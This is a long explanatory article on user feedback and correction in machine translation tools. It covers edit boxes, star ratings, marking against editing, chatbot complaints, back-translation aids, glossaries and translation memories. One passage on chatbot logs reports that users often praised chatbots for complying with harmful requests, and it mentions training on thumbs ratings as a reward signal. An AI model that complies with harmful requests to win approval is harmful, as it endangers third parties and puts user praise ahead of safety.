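People have reason to suspect that the cost of checking edits led to the closures, though neither Google nor Microsoft has said so. Benjamin, who ran the four-year test of Google Translate, argues in Teach You Backwards that Google does not know how well its contributors speak a language, so it must either accept their edits without checking them or have people check them. He thinks a machine cannot check the edits because users submit them when the machine's best effort has failed.

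By a rough estimate, Google would need about 104 full-time reviewers to check users' edits to its translations. It translates about a trillion words a month, or 50 billion sentences at 20 words each. If users submitted one edit for every 100,000 sentences, there would be 500,000 edits a month. At two minutes an edit, reviewing them would take about 16,700 hours a month, assuming each reviewer works 160 of those hours.

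The trillion-word figure is the only published one. It includes text translated in Google Search and through phone cameras, where people may have no edit box. The other assumptions are guesses, and some of them matter a lot.

| Change to the assumptions | Edits for people to review each month | Hours | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500,000 | 16,700 | 104 |
| One edit per million sentences | 50,000 | 1,700 | 10 |
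| One edit per 10,000 sentences | 5,000,000 | 167,000 | 1,042 |
| Five minutes per edit | 500,000 | 41,700 | 260 |
| Five people review every edit | 500,000 | 83,300 | 521 |
| Software settles 80% of edits | 100,000 | 3,300 | 21 |

Five reviewers per edit is plausible, since Google asked for five approvals in Contribute. Even so, the costs are modest for a company of Google's size. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, the first row costs about $6 million a year, or less than one cent for each of Google Translate's billion users.

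The approach in the last row has also become more realistic since Benjamin wrote. Companies often run a fast, cheap model for everyday requests and have a slower, more capable one available. Since June 2026, Microsoft has let developers choose between a neural translation model and a large language model for each request. The more capable model could do the first check of each proposed correction to the other model's translations. It should detect a missing *nicht* fairly easily when given the source, the translation and the correction together.

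The total of 104 reviewers is also misleading because they are not interchangeable. Google Translate covers almost 250 languages. If the edits were spread evenly, each language would get 2,000 a month, or about 67 hours of work, which is less than half a full-time job. But use is very uneven. If English to Spanish accounted for a tenth of all words, its 50,000 edits would keep ten people busy. A language with a millionth of the words would produce one edit every two months, and Google would still need to find someone able to judge it.

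Google would need about 500 people to do work that fills 104 jobs if it kept two reviewers on call for each language, so that one could check the other or go on holiday. A reviewer also has to know both languages in a translation. Yao counts more than 60,000 possible language pairs, so the average pair would receive about eight edits a month. Few people could review an edit to a translation from Fulfulde to Malayalam.

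The rate of edits would also vary by language. In Benjamin's tests, Google Translate failed 12.5% of the time in Afrikaans and 70% of the time in Zulu. These figures are several years old, but they show why assuming one rate for all languages is unrealistic. Small languages may receive many corrections for each sentence translated, especially when their speakers organise. One full-time reviewer spending two minutes on each of the 52,600 Fulfulde contributions would have needed about eleven months.

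Cost is therefore a weak reason to leave out corrections in German or Spanish, but a much stronger one in languages with few qualified reviewers, which often have the worst translations. Software is also least able to help with these languages, because a model that translates a language badly will probably judge corrections to it badly too. Makers could work with a known group of speakers instead of an anonymous crowd. Microsoft, for example, has a form where language communities can offer to become partners and help add their language to its translator.

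Google's decision in 2024 doesn't fit well with the idea that money is the main obstacle. It ended a programme in which volunteers checked each other's work without pay, but kept the box in which any user can type an edit. A company whose main concern was money would keep ratings, which are cheap to count, and drop written corrections, which someone has to read. It would also keep corrections longest in the big languages. Google may now use software to filter the edits users type, or have staff read a sample. It is also possible that nobody reads most of them, in which case keeping the box costs very little.

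### A preference for signals from ordinary use

Bittlingmayer told Slator that the best feedback is "incidental", meaning that it comes from people's normal use of a product. For example, people click on a search result because they want to read it, and the search company learns from millions of these clicks without asking for feedback. But an edit button attracts only the few people with the time and confidence to use it, and ratings can be unreliable too.

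The analogy with search has a weakness. People who open a web page can usually tell whether it answers their question, but a user who copies a German sentence that is missing the word *nicht* ("not") may seem satisfied only because they can't read it.

Incidental feedback can still be precise. Professional translators correct machine drafts as part of their job, and the finished text shows exactly what was wrong with the draft. Read this way, Bittlingmayer's remark supports building correction into people's work, and doesn't justify simply removing the edit button. But much of this work happens in paid products, where confidentiality terms like DeepL's keep the edits out of the shared model.

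Neither Google nor Microsoft gave this preference as a reason for its closure, so it remains an inference. A company that acted on it would have to record what people copy, rephrase or choose from a list of alternatives, and its privacy policy should mention this. The company would probably also announce improvements that came from such data. The preference cannot explain much about a service like Azure Translator, because its maker keeps no record of the text and could learn very little about translation from clicks alone.

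### Fear of a record of known errors

A company that stores a report about a dangerous mistranslation can no longer claim it didn't know. If the same error later injures someone, a lawyer may ask when the first report arrived and what the company did in response. A cautious legal department might prefer that the company not collect such reports, particularly when it has no staff to act on them.

The evidence for this motive is only circumstantial. Teach You Backwards reports that Google declined to respond to a 2019 ProPublica investigation into the use of its translations in immigration cases. When Reuters asked in 2023 about machine translation in asylum cases, a Google spokesperson said that the company tested every language rigorously and that the tool was free. DeepL's terms for its free service exclude liability for accuracy. These companies are plainly careful about blame, but that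 doesn't show that any of them removed a correction button to avoid it.

There is also evidence against the idea that makers leave out correction tools because they fear creating records of faults. Google's feedback form lets users report that a translation has an unintended meaning or is offensive, and Apple stores the version of the model that produced a reported output. A company that feared such records would be unlikely to collect them. Refusing reports also does not prevent records, because journalists, courts and customers keep their own. A maker that can show it received a report and repaired the fault may be better off than one that never asked for reports, though this depends on its legal duties.

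An outsider could probably confirm the motive only through a former employee or internal emails that came out in a lawsuit. It would be weaker evidence if a company deleted error reports much sooner than comparable data, or accepted complaints about style but offered no way to report a dangerous mistake.

### Simplicity and neglect

An edit box is hard to fit into some translation features. According to Yao, Google can lay a translation over a menu seen through a phone's camera, or play it through headphones while someone is speaking. Users of these features are trying to order lunch or follow a conversation. A designer could reasonably argue that feedback buttons would help the few people who pressed them but get in the way of a billion users.

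Keeping a small screen simple is a good reason to put the correction control in a menu, or in a history that people can open later, but a much weaker reason to leave it out. NICT's VoiceTra collects reports about translated speech on a phone. Google has added more buttons to its Android app, including one for pronunciation practice in April 2026. When a maker keeps adding features to a screen but leaves out corrections, lack of space is unlikely to be the reason. Simplicity is a more plausible reason when correction is missing only from the camera and headphone modes and is still easy to find on a computer.

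A correction tool may also stop working without anyone having decided to drop it, whether over privacy, cost or anything else. One team builds a feedback form, the product changes, the team moves on to other work, and the submissions end up in a database that no one is assigned to read. A company might reply that its staff have limited time and other repairs came first. That is fair, but the company should then stop telling users that their suggestions will improve the product.

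Google and Microsoft closed their tools deliberately. Both published notices, and Microsoft gave customers a date several months in advance. Neglect seems a better explanation for the edit link that a Bing user could not find, although Microsoft's help page described it. An outsider who suspects neglect can report the broken control. Somebody is still responsible for it if the company repairs it or explains that it was removed on purpose, but probably nobody is if months pass without a reply and the instructions stay on the help page.

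## Choosing what to ask the user for

The more a tool's makers could learn from a piece of feedback, the more time and knowledge the user generally needs to give it.

Suppose a bilingual user asks a tool to translate "I will be unavailable tomorrow" and gets *Ich werde morgen verfügbar sein*, which leaves out *nicht* ("not"). The tool's maker could ask this user for any of five things.

| Request | What the user does | What the maker learns |
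|---|---|---|
| Thumbs or stars | Clicks once | Something about this translation displeased someone |
| A reason from a list | Clicks two or three times | The meaning is wrong, but not where |
| Marking the wrong words | Reads both sentences and clicks on words | Possibly nothing, because the missing word isn't there to click on |
| A full edit | Reads both sentences and types | *Nicht* is missing, and where it belongs |
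| Nothing (implicit feedback) | Carries on as usual | The user retyped the sentence, for whatever reason |

The table leaves out reliability. It supports asking for an edit whenever users have the patience to type one, but people who type edits also change things that were right, and a rating may depend little on the translation.

### Star ratings and search queries at eBay

eBay translates sellers' product titles for foreign shoppers. On its Spanish site, a shopper who moved the mouse over a translated title saw the English original and five stars for rating the translation. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, analysed about 148,000 of these ratings, covering 69,412 titles. Half the titles had five stars.

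The researchers checked the ratings against expert opinion in two ways. First, three bilingual annotators gave their own star ratings to 1,000 of the titles. Their average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (Spearman's rho, which runs from −1 to 1, was −0.05). But the experts hardly agreed with one another either (Fleiss' kappa was 0.12, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Ratings that inconsistent can't correlate strongly with anything, so this check shows that star ratings of product titles are unreliable whoever gives them, not that shoppers are worse judges than experts.

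In the second check, three other expert annotators only had to decide whether they agreed with a shopper's rating. This was easier, and their kappa was 0.45. They endorsed 42.3% of 2,000 ratings, mostly the high ones. The researchers had balanced the sample, so it presumably contained more low ratings than the site as a whole, and the annotators might have endorsed a larger share of the full collection.

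One of the disputed titles advertised bean seeds in three colours, "yellow Berggold, purple King and green Top Crop". Shoppers gave the Spanish version one star, while the experts gave it 4.66 on average. The translation left "Bean Bush" in English and moved "King" to the end of the title, where it became part of the green variety's name, so a gardener might well have thought one star was fair.

Shoppers also had no instructions, while the experts had a written scale on which a clumsy translation that kept all the information earned four stars and only a fluent one earned five. A shopper may have been rating the grammar, the photograph, the product or the last delivery, and Kreutzer and colleagues could not tell which.

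A list of reasons might have separated these cases. If shoppers who gave one star could then have chosen between "wrong meaning", "bad Spanish" and "problem with the item", eBay could have set aside the complaints about items. The researchers did not test this. Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control*, a chapter of a guidebook for designers of AI products, recommends that answer options should usually be mutually exclusive and together cover every useful opinion. Google Translate's six reasons don't quite meet this standard, since a sentence can be both awkward and too formal.

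eBay also had a source of implicit feedback in its search box. One Spanish shopper typed *candado bicicleta*, meaning a padlock for a bicycle. eBay's software translated this into "bicycle lock", searched the English listings, and translated the titles it found into Spanish. In one of them "lock" came back as *cerradura*, which usually means the kind of lock that is built into a door. When a shopper clicked on a title, the researchers assumed that the product was roughly what the shopper wanted. The query then showed which Spanish words the shopper would have used for it.

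They scored each translated title by the share of the query's words it contained. The title with *cerradura* contained *bicicleta* but not *candado*, so it scored 0.5. They discarded searches if the query was the same in both languages or if more than 90% of the translated query's words were missing from the English title. That left 164,065 examples, 15% of the original collection.

The researchers then trained an English–Spanish model that had never seen a product title, using each kind of feedback in turn. They measured the results with BLEU and translation edit rate (TER), which is roughly the number of edits per 100 words needed to turn the output into a human translation. A lower TER is better. For some models, they also measured how many of the words in shoppers' queries appeared in the translated titles.

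| What the model learned from | BLEU | TER | Query words found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No eBay data | 28.38 | 57.58 | 46% |
| Star ratings as a reward signal | 28.19 | 57.80 | – |
| Randomised ratings as a reward signal | 28.19 | 57.64 | – |
| All the translations that shoppers had rated | 34.47 | 47.97 | 63% |
| Only those with five stars | 34.35 | 47.99 | – |
| A random selection of the same size | 34.16 | 48.12 | – |
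| All the translations from the search data | 34.39 | 47.94 | 63% |
| The search data, with a reward for matching the query | 34.52 | 46.91 | 68% |

The star ratings worked no better than random numbers as a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to increase). The model improved a lot when it imitated translations that eBay's existing system had already produced, but it did about as well with a random selection of them as with the five-star ones. Almost all of this improvement came from learning the language of product titles rather than from the ratings.

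The search queries helped, though mainly with word choice. Rewarding titles for matching the queries raised BLEU by only 0.13 over training on the same data without the reward, but it raised the share of query words in the titles from 63% to 68%. The researchers had to combine the reward with ordinary training, because otherwise the model would have learned to write titles containing only the query.

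The queries were useful because shoppers had a reason to get them right. A shopper who wanted a padlock typed the word for it in a language they could read. Few translation tools have anything comparable, because someone who pastes a letter into a translation box hasn't already typed any of the words that should appear in the translation.

### Marking errors or correcting them

In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) compared asking people to edit a translation in full with asking them only to mark the wrong words, which takes less effort. They recruited ten native German speakers with advanced English, eight of them students of translation or interpreting. Each worked through about 300 machine-translated sentences from TED talks, correcting 100, marking errors in another 100, and choosing between the two methods for the rest.

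Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it, and on average 42 seconds longer, which implies roughly 10 seconds for marking and 50 for correcting. The researchers then trained the translation model further on about a thousand sentences of each kind.

| | Marking | Correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate time per sentence | 10 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Sentences left as they were | 26.2% | 0.3% |
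| Agreement between annotators (1 is perfect) | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Annotators' agreement with their own earlier answers | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| BLEU after training (23.9 before) | 24.6 | 24.6 |
| New translations that raters found better | 43.0% | 49.1% |
| New translations that raters found worse | 36.4% | 34.7% |

Marking and correcting translations worked equally well for training the model, as measured by BLEU. When the researchers used only a fifth of the corrections, about as many as people could produce in the time it took to mark all the sentences, BLEU reached just 24.1. Marking became the better use of people's time after about five and a half hours of total work. But the gains were small with either method, and bilingual raters thought more than a third of the new translations were worse than the old ones.

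The second row of the table shows the main weakness of edits, which is that people also change wording that was already correct. The two sets of sentences were of similar quality, yet people who could retype a sentence almost never left one unchanged. In one example, the model translated "It was a thick forest" as *Es war ein dicker Wald*. *Dick* is the word for a thick book, and a forest should be *dicht*. The annotator fixed this, but also replaced the correct *Es war* ("it was") with the longer *Es handelte sich um*. A maker who compared the two versions word by word would conclude that the model had made several errors when it had made one.

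Annotators also missed plausible-looking errors. The model had changed the software name "cadnano" to "Caboano", and the name was still wrong in the corrected version. An edited sentence may therefore contain errors, even when the editor is training to be a translator.

Marking has a more serious limitation, because participants could click on wrong words but could not show that a word was missing or that the order was wrong. They could not have marked the lost "not" or many of the words that neural systems drop. They noticed this and asked for a way to mark missing parts. A designer could provide one by making the spaces between words clickable as well.

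When they had the choice, participants marked 61.9% of sentences and corrected the others. Several explained that they marked single wrong words but corrected sentences that needed new words or a different word order. In the survey afterwards, however, 60% said they generally preferred correcting, even though it was slower and they were paid a fixed €100. Offering both on the same screen seems sensible.

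The experiment also helps explain why eBay's star ratings failed. Kreutzer and colleagues reduced each marked sentence to a single score, the share of words marked wrong, and training on those scores still raised BLEU to 24.5. One number per sentence can be enough if it comes from someone who has read both versions carefully. eBay's shoppers may have only glanced at a title before rating it.

### Feedback in chatbot conversations

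People who use a chatbot to translate often give feedback without opening a form. Researchers who study chat logs usually sort this feedback into five types. A user who sees a wrong German translation might rephrase the request ("Tell her I won't be there tomorrow"), say it's wrong without correcting it ("That's wrong"), point out the mistake ("You left out the *not*"), ask for clarification ("Does this mean I'm away?"), or say thank you.

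Estimates of how often users give feedback differ widely. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a collection of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, of which only 3.9% contained feedback, much of it as vague as "wrong" or "try again". Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 109 conversations message by message, including 34 from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to a GPT model in exchange for their logs. In 30 of those 34, the user's second message contained feedback.

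Part of the difference probably comes from the samples, since a conversation with a single request can't contain any feedback on the answer. Another part comes from how feedback is detected. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label the same conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback they had found by hand, and 39% of what it labelled as feedback was something else. A company that relies on such software to collect complaints would miss most of them, although newer models may do better.

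Praise was a poor guide to quality in logs from a site where people test chatbots against each other. Many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get the chatbot to do something harmful, and users praised it for complying. This matters for developers who train chatbots on user approval, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it used thumbs ratings as a reward signal for ChatGPT.

Complaints were more promising, but Liu and colleagues could not use them to improve models consistently. They had GPT-4o-mini replace answers that users had complained about, working from either the original request alone or the request and the complaint. Then they trained smaller models on the new answers. For Vicuna, a small model, trained on the WildChat data, including the complaints raised the score on a test of short questions from 6.38 to 6.86. On a test of longer, harder tasks, it lowered the score from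 28.0 to 23.4, below the 26.0 Vicuna had scored with no extra training. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the conclusion that such feedback is too noisy to use. They damaged 500 good answers in four ways, for example by removing a condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. As with a lost "not", the result looks complete. They then asked a larger and a smaller model to improve the answers, with and without simulated user feedback, and repeated the test with real complaints from 1,000 conversations.

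| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged answers, larger model | 86% | 96% |
| Damaged answers, smaller model | 43% | 78% |
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

They think earlier studies missed this benefit because of how those studies judged answers. A judge that can't spot an error has no reason to prefer the answer without it. From the real conversations, they took the cases where only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked another model which version was better. It chose the fixed version in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

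Liu and colleagues' results partly support this. In one comparison, a scoring model ranked the answer written with the complaint above the one written without it only 19% of the time. This rose to 48% when the scoring model could also see the complaint, which is still no better than a tie, so poor judging can't be the whole explanation. The figures for real conversations in the table above are also less reliable than those for damaged answers, because a model decided whether each problem was fixed, and on real conversations it agreed only weakly with a human (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for damaged answers).

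On balance, a specific complaint seems to help a model repair the answer it refers to. It is much less clear that training on thousands of complaints improves answers to other people. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort the feedback, and it classified only 47.9% as something that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is adding a requirement, not pointing out an error. In translation, "make it more formal" is usually a personal preference, but "you left out the *not*" points to an error that should be fixed for everyone.

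To find out why so much feedback is vague, Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 chatbot users. Some could tell an answer was wrong but found it hard to explain why. Others were too busy to check the output, or had learned that correcting the chatbot took longer than doing the work themselves. Several of the five less experienced users didn't know they could give feedback.

The researchers then built a version of ChatGPT in which users could highlight words in an answer and comment on them, or open a panel with questions from the model about what exactly was wrong. Twenty people tried both versions on writing tasks, and they gave more and better feedback with the added tools. These participants were writing about their own experiences, so they could easily recognise a mistake. For a translation tool, highlighting with a comment is a good compromise between marking and editing. A user can type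 "Something is missing here" in a few seconds, whereas plain marking can't report missing text.

None of these chat studies was about translation, and comparable evidence from translation services is scarce. Liebling, Robertson and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities for Human-centered Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*, knew of no published research that used the logs of such services to study how people behave on them. Makers should therefore have bilingual people check a sample before treating copying or rephrasing as a sign of how good a translation is.

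### Users who cannot read the translation

All of these requests assume that the user can recognise an error. The English speaker who sends *Ich werde morgen verfügbar sein* to a German colleague can't, and could only guess if asked for a rating. The tool has to give this person some information before they can give useful feedback.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested four aids to help people decide whether to share a machine translation. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish to imagine that a neighbour needed official COVID-19 advice in Spanish. For each of 20 English sentences, participants saw a machine translation and decided whether it was safe to share or needed a bilingual reviewer. They then saw the sentence again with one of the four aids and could change their decision.

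- Error highlights coloured the Spanish words that a quality-checking program considered wrong.
- An explanation, written by a language model, described the quality of the translation in one or two sentences.
- A back-translation showed the Spanish text translated back into English.
- A question-and-answer table listed questions about the English sentence, each with one answer from the original and one from the back-translation. Matching answers had a different colour from conflicting ones.

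For the lost "not", the table might ask "Will the sender be available tomorrow?" and show "No" beside "Yes".

| Aid | Correct decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Mental burden (1–7) | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% | 4.94 | 3.89 |
| Explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% | 4.06 | 4.11 |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 4.06 | 4.06 |
| Question-and-answer table | 76.5% | 7.8% | 4.00 | 4.22 |

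Highlights, which coloured words that the participants couldn't read, were the only aid that did not significantly improve people's decisions. Explanations helped somewhat, but led people to abandon correct decisions more often than any other aid did. The two aids that let people compare English with English did best, with no statistically significant difference between them.

Even with the question-and-answer table, people were wrong almost a quarter of the time. Ten of the 20 translations were safe to share, so someone who gave the same answer every time would have been right half the time. With most of the aids, participants were better at approving good translations than at catching bad ones, though catching bad ones matters more in a clinic. The researchers chose sentences with deliberately inserted errors, on which bilingual annotators mostly agreed, so real errors may be harder to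 judge. The best two aids also depend on a good back-translation, which speakers of Fulfulde may not be able to get.

A user with these aids still can't supply the right German or Spanish, but can usefully report several other things:

- What they meant. "I will not be there tomorrow" is a correction of the meaning, and software can use it to produce a new translation.
- A mismatch in the back-translation. This is only a suspicion, because the error may have occurred on the way back.
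- Which words are names. Amikai, an early maker of translated chat software, let users put marks around text that should stay as it was. Flournoy and Callison-Burch, in *Secondary Benefits of Feedback and User Interaction in Machine Translation Tools*, show what happened without them. "Nick read War and Peace" became a Spanish phrase in which Nick was a notch in a surface.
- How the other person reacted. A confused reply is evidence that something went wrong, even if nobody can yet tell what.

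The recipient may know only the language of the translation, and back-translation doesn't help someone who can't read the original. Amikai's chat program had a button marked "Huh?" beside every translated message. Pressing it told the sender that the message made no sense, so the sender could rephrase it. But the button works only if the reader is puzzled, and the German colleague who reads that the sender is available tomorrow has no reason to press it.

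Some users get help from a person who has seen many more translations than they have. Liebling and colleagues describe librarians who introduce immigrants to translation apps. An app's maker could ask these librarians about recurring errors, since they have used the app repeatedly and a visitor may have to judge it from a single attempt.

### A procedure for choosing

Microsoft and Google both publish advice on feedback for designers of AI products, though neither wrote it specifically for translation. Together with the experiments, this advice suggests an order for making the decisions.

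1. **Decide who will use the answers.** Microsoft's *Encourage explicit feedback on individual system outputs* advises collecting information that means something to the user and that the team can use for improvement. It adds that free-text comments need a process for interpreting them. A team with nobody to judge Finnish edits could still collect marked words and count which ones recur.

2. **Find out what the user can read.** The form can ask "Do you read German?" once and remember the answer. People who say no should get questions about what they meant, not about the German.

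3. **Consider what happens if the translation is wrong.** When the stakes are high, the tool should deal with doubts before anyone relies on the text. Microsoft's *HAX Design Library* suggests asking the user to resolve an ambiguity before the system acts, or falling back on another strategy. In healthcare, according to Liebling and colleagues, several studies recommend phrases that professionals have translated in advance. A warning is usually better than a refusal to show the translation. Savoldi and colleagues cite research in which users disliked having doubtful translations withheld and found numerical quality scores hard to interpret.

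4. **Ask for the least effort first.** A thumbs-down can open a short list of reasons, then the option to mark words or gaps, and finally an edit box that already contains the translation. Every step after the first should be optional, so that someone who gives up halfway has still sent a report.

5. **Tell users what will change, and for whom.** Google PAIR contrasts a bare "Thanks for your feedback" with messages that explain when a change will happen and what it will affect. A translation tool could write "We'll use your version in your own translations from now on", provided that this is true.

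The table applies these steps to different users.

| User | Low stakes, such as a menu or a chat | High stakes, such as a medical letter |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the original | A back-translation and the question "Is this what you meant?" | A question-and-answer table, then a bilingual reviewer |
| Reads only the translation | A "Huh?" button that reaches the sender | The same button, and a way to contact a person who knows the facts |
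| Reads both | Marking of words and gaps, with an optional edit | A full edit, which a second person checks |
| Translates professionally | Nothing extra, since the finished text contains the corrections | The finished text, with a reason for each change of meaning |

The last row depends on the customer's permission to use the text. Google PAIR advises makers to get permission before collecting implicit feedback and to let people opt out.

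Sometimes a tool shouldn't interrupt the user to ask for feedback. Microsoft warns that giving feedback can be dangerous while driving, and a patient describing chest pain through a phone shouldn't have to rate each sentence. The tool could keep a history, with the user's consent, and ask about it later. Microsoft also warns that people with moderate opinions tend not to respond, so even a well-designed form will mostly attract people who are delighted or annoyed. To find out how often translations are wrong, a maker has to pay bilingual people to check a random sample of all of them, including the many that nobody commented on.

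## Making a correction take effect

Suppose a bilingual user has changed *Ich werde morgen verfügbar sein* to *Ich werde morgen nicht verfügbar sein*, and the tool has saved the English sentence, its own translation and the edit. The tool's maker still has to decide how widely the edit should apply. A narrow method, such as storing the corrected sentence, works at once and is easy to undo, but the error may come back when someone words the sentence differently. Changing the model's weights could in principle fix every wording, but it takes longer and may break translations that were correct.

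### Editable text and stored phrases

The narrowest method is to let people edit the translation directly. The edit takes effect immediately, and the user can undo it with a keystroke. But it changes only that text, so the same error can recur in the next message. If the tool doesn't save the edit together with the original sentence, it also loses the data that all the wider methods need.

A tool can also store the corrected phrase in a table of approved translations. Before running the model, the software looks up the user's input in the table and returns the stored translation if it finds an exact match. A new row takes effect from the next request, and deleting the row undoes the correction. The correction applies to everyone who shares the table, which may be one account or all users.

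A table like this would explain Martin Benjamin's results with Google Translate. When he typed "through thick and thin", which means "in good times and bad", he got two French expressions with the right meaning, both with the badge for translations that volunteers had verified. He then tried "through thick and through thin", a variant from a Randy Travis song, and the full sentence "She stuck by me through thick and thin". Both times Google Translate gave a word-for-word translation that made no sense in French. The same happened in Spanish and Italian. Teach You Backwards concludes that Google had learned some stock phrases from its volunteers but hadn't worked out how to get them into its neural network. This is an inference, because Benjamin could only see the output, and Google has since changed its models.

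A stored phrase can also apply too widely. Volunteers had approved "Keep it going" as the English for the Italian *Continua*, which can be correct in some contexts. On a shopping site that used Google Translate, *Continua* was the label of the "Next" button, so the button appeared as "Keep it going" and Benjamin couldn't find it.

Stored phrases are therefore best for short, fixed texts whose context the maker knows, such as button labels and standard warnings. Each row should record where the phrase appears. It should also have a review date, because the table will keep returning the old answer after the model has learned a better one.

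### How software enforces a glossary

A glossary works on terms inside a sentence, so an entry often still works when the surrounding wording changes. An organisation that adds the pair *unavailable* = *nicht verfügbar* could fix the translations of both "I will be unavailable tomorrow" and "Dr Weber is unavailable until Monday".

Some products let staff make such an entry directly from a user's correction. Intento, which connects businesses to translation systems, describes this process in its help page *User Feedback*. A user submits the source text, the machine's translation and a better one. A reviewer opens the submission, records a verdict, chooses a draft glossary and enters the term with its translation. Once the organisation puts the glossary into use, the entry can affect the next request, and anyone with access can delete it.

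The software then has to make the model use the term, and developers have found three ways to do this.

**Constrained decoding** enforces glossary terms while the software searches for a translation. Translation software often builds several candidate sentences in parallel, word by word, and keeps the most probable ones (beam search). Constrained decoding also tracks which glossary terms each candidate contains, and accepts a finished sentence only if it contains all of them. Liao and Melero (2026), in *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*, note that this early method made translation slower and less fluent.

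**Training on marked terms** teaches the model to follow a glossary. Developers insert the required translation after the term in the source sentence, for example "I will be unavailable [nicht verfügbar] tomorrow", and train the model on many such sentences with their correct translations. The model learns to copy the marked words into a suitable place in its translation. Customers can then add new terms without further training.

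**Prompting** puts the glossary in a language model's input, with an instruction to follow it. The terminology test in *North Small Translate* (2026) gave each model the source text and a glossary, and required it to apply the terms and return only the translation.

Only constrained decoding guarantees that the glossary's exact words appear, but inserting them unchanged breaks the grammar when the sentence needs a different form. German needs an ending on the adjective in "the unavailable doctor", *der nicht verfügbare Arzt*. If the software has to use the glossary's *nicht verfügbar*, it produces the incorrect *der nicht verfügbar Arzt*. Polish nouns change even more. The sample data from WMT (2026), an annual machine translation conference that runs competitions, gives *wał rozrządu* as the Polish for "camshaft", but the sample translation uses *wału rozrządu* after one preposition and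 *wale rozrządu* after another.

A model that has been trained to use marked terms, or is given them in a prompt, can add the right ending, but it can also fail to use the term. To teach endings, Liao and Melero's team at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center reduced some glossary entries to their dictionary form but left the translations in the training data unchanged, so the model had to learn to produce the form each sentence needed.

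### How well glossaries work

In WMT's 2025 terminology competition, the two leading systems used the required terms 99.1% and 98.2% of the time when translating from English into Spanish, German and Russian. Those tests supplied the terms sentence by sentence. The 2026 competition used documents of around 2,000 words, with one glossary for a whole collection of texts. It also added Polish and Basque, in which words take many forms, and accepted a term in any grammatical form. Liao and Melero list the leading results among 22 submissions, along with chrF++, a score for how closely the wording matches a human translation.

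| Translation | Required terms used | English to Polish | Spanish to Basque | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 96.4% | 93.6% | 99.1% | 100 |
| Agentic-OPUS | 95.7% | 95.4% | 96.0% | 75.3 |
| COZY flash | 95.4% | 94.4% | 96.3% | 74.4 |
| HW-TSC | 95.3% | 95.8% | 94.8% | 73.8 |
| COZY | 95.0% | 93.6% | 96.4% | 75.6 |
| SalamandraTA v3.0 | 94.2% | 93.2% | 95.2% | 74.6 |

If a tool translates each glossary term correctly 95% of the time and the misses are independent, a medical letter with ten of these terms has a 40% chance of containing at least one wrong term (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The tool should therefore check its output for the required terms and show the user any that are missing.

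The average may also be too optimistic for corrected terms, because many glossary entries are words the model would have chosen anyway. When Liao and Melero translated their training candidates without a glossary, the model produced every required term in 47.5% of them. In *Lingua Custodi's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task* (2025), small language models that got the glossary in a prompt used specialist terms correctly only about 40–55% of the time. With glossaries of words picked at random from the text, they got 77–96% right, because most of those words were ordinary. Users nearly always correct words that the model gets wrong on its own, so makers should measure success on those words separately.

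Training can help with the difficult terms. Liao and Melero trained six versions of a model, each on the same number of terminology examples. The version trained only on examples the older model already got right used 78.7% of the required terms, while the version trained only on examples the older model had failed on used 89.9%. But these are the two extremes, and choosing the failed examples gained only 1.3 points over an ordinary random sample, which already contained many difficult examples.

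The language and topic of a text also matter. GGLab's *Sigturk Shared Task Eacl26* (2026) summarises a competition on scientific texts in English and Turkish. A small model with extra training beat GPT-5.2 at correcting translations with a glossary, but all the models were well behind human experts at following expert terminology.

In Polish, by contrast, three of the systems in the table used the glossary more often than the human reference did, but that did not necessarily make them better. The Polish glossary gave *klapa bagażnika* for both "boot lid" and "trunk lid", the British and American names for the same part. A system that follows it translates "both the boot lid and the trunk lid" as *zarówno klapa bagażnika, jak i klapa bagażnika*, which names the same thing twice. Any editor would change one of the two terms, and the program that Liao and Melero used to estimate quality scored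 the version with a second, different term 0.13 higher. Liao and Melero therefore accepted an automatic revision only if it raised the quality score without lowering the number of correct terms in the document. A human reviewer might sensibly allow an exception for a sentence like this one.

The software first has to detect that a term is present. To save space, Liao and Melero's system gave the model only the glossary entries whose source terms it found in each part of the document. If the software doesn't recognise an inflected form of a term, the entry never reaches the model, and the glossary seems to have no effect.

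Some words shouldn't go into a glossary. "Unavailable" is *nicht verfügbar* for a doctor, but *nicht lieferbar* is usually better for a sold-out product. An entry for "unavailable" also wouldn't help with "I will not attend", where the model could drop the "not" in the same way.

### Translation memories

Once someone approves the corrected German sentence, the software can save it with the English original in a translation memory. If the same English sentence appears again, the translator gets the approved version. For a similar sentence, the software shows the stored pair as a suggestion or passes it to the model as an example. Everyone who shares the memory can use a new pair immediately, and deleting the pair removes the correction from future translations.

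The method works well for contracts, manuals and other repetitive texts. Its main weakness is that similar sentences can have opposite meanings. Deleting two of the 30 characters in "I will be unavailable tomorrow" gives "I will be available tomorrow", so the two sentences are 93% alike by a simple count of edited characters. If the software reused the German translation of one for the other, it would produce the error that the correction was meant to fix. A tool should automatically insert only exact matches, and even those can be wrong in another context.

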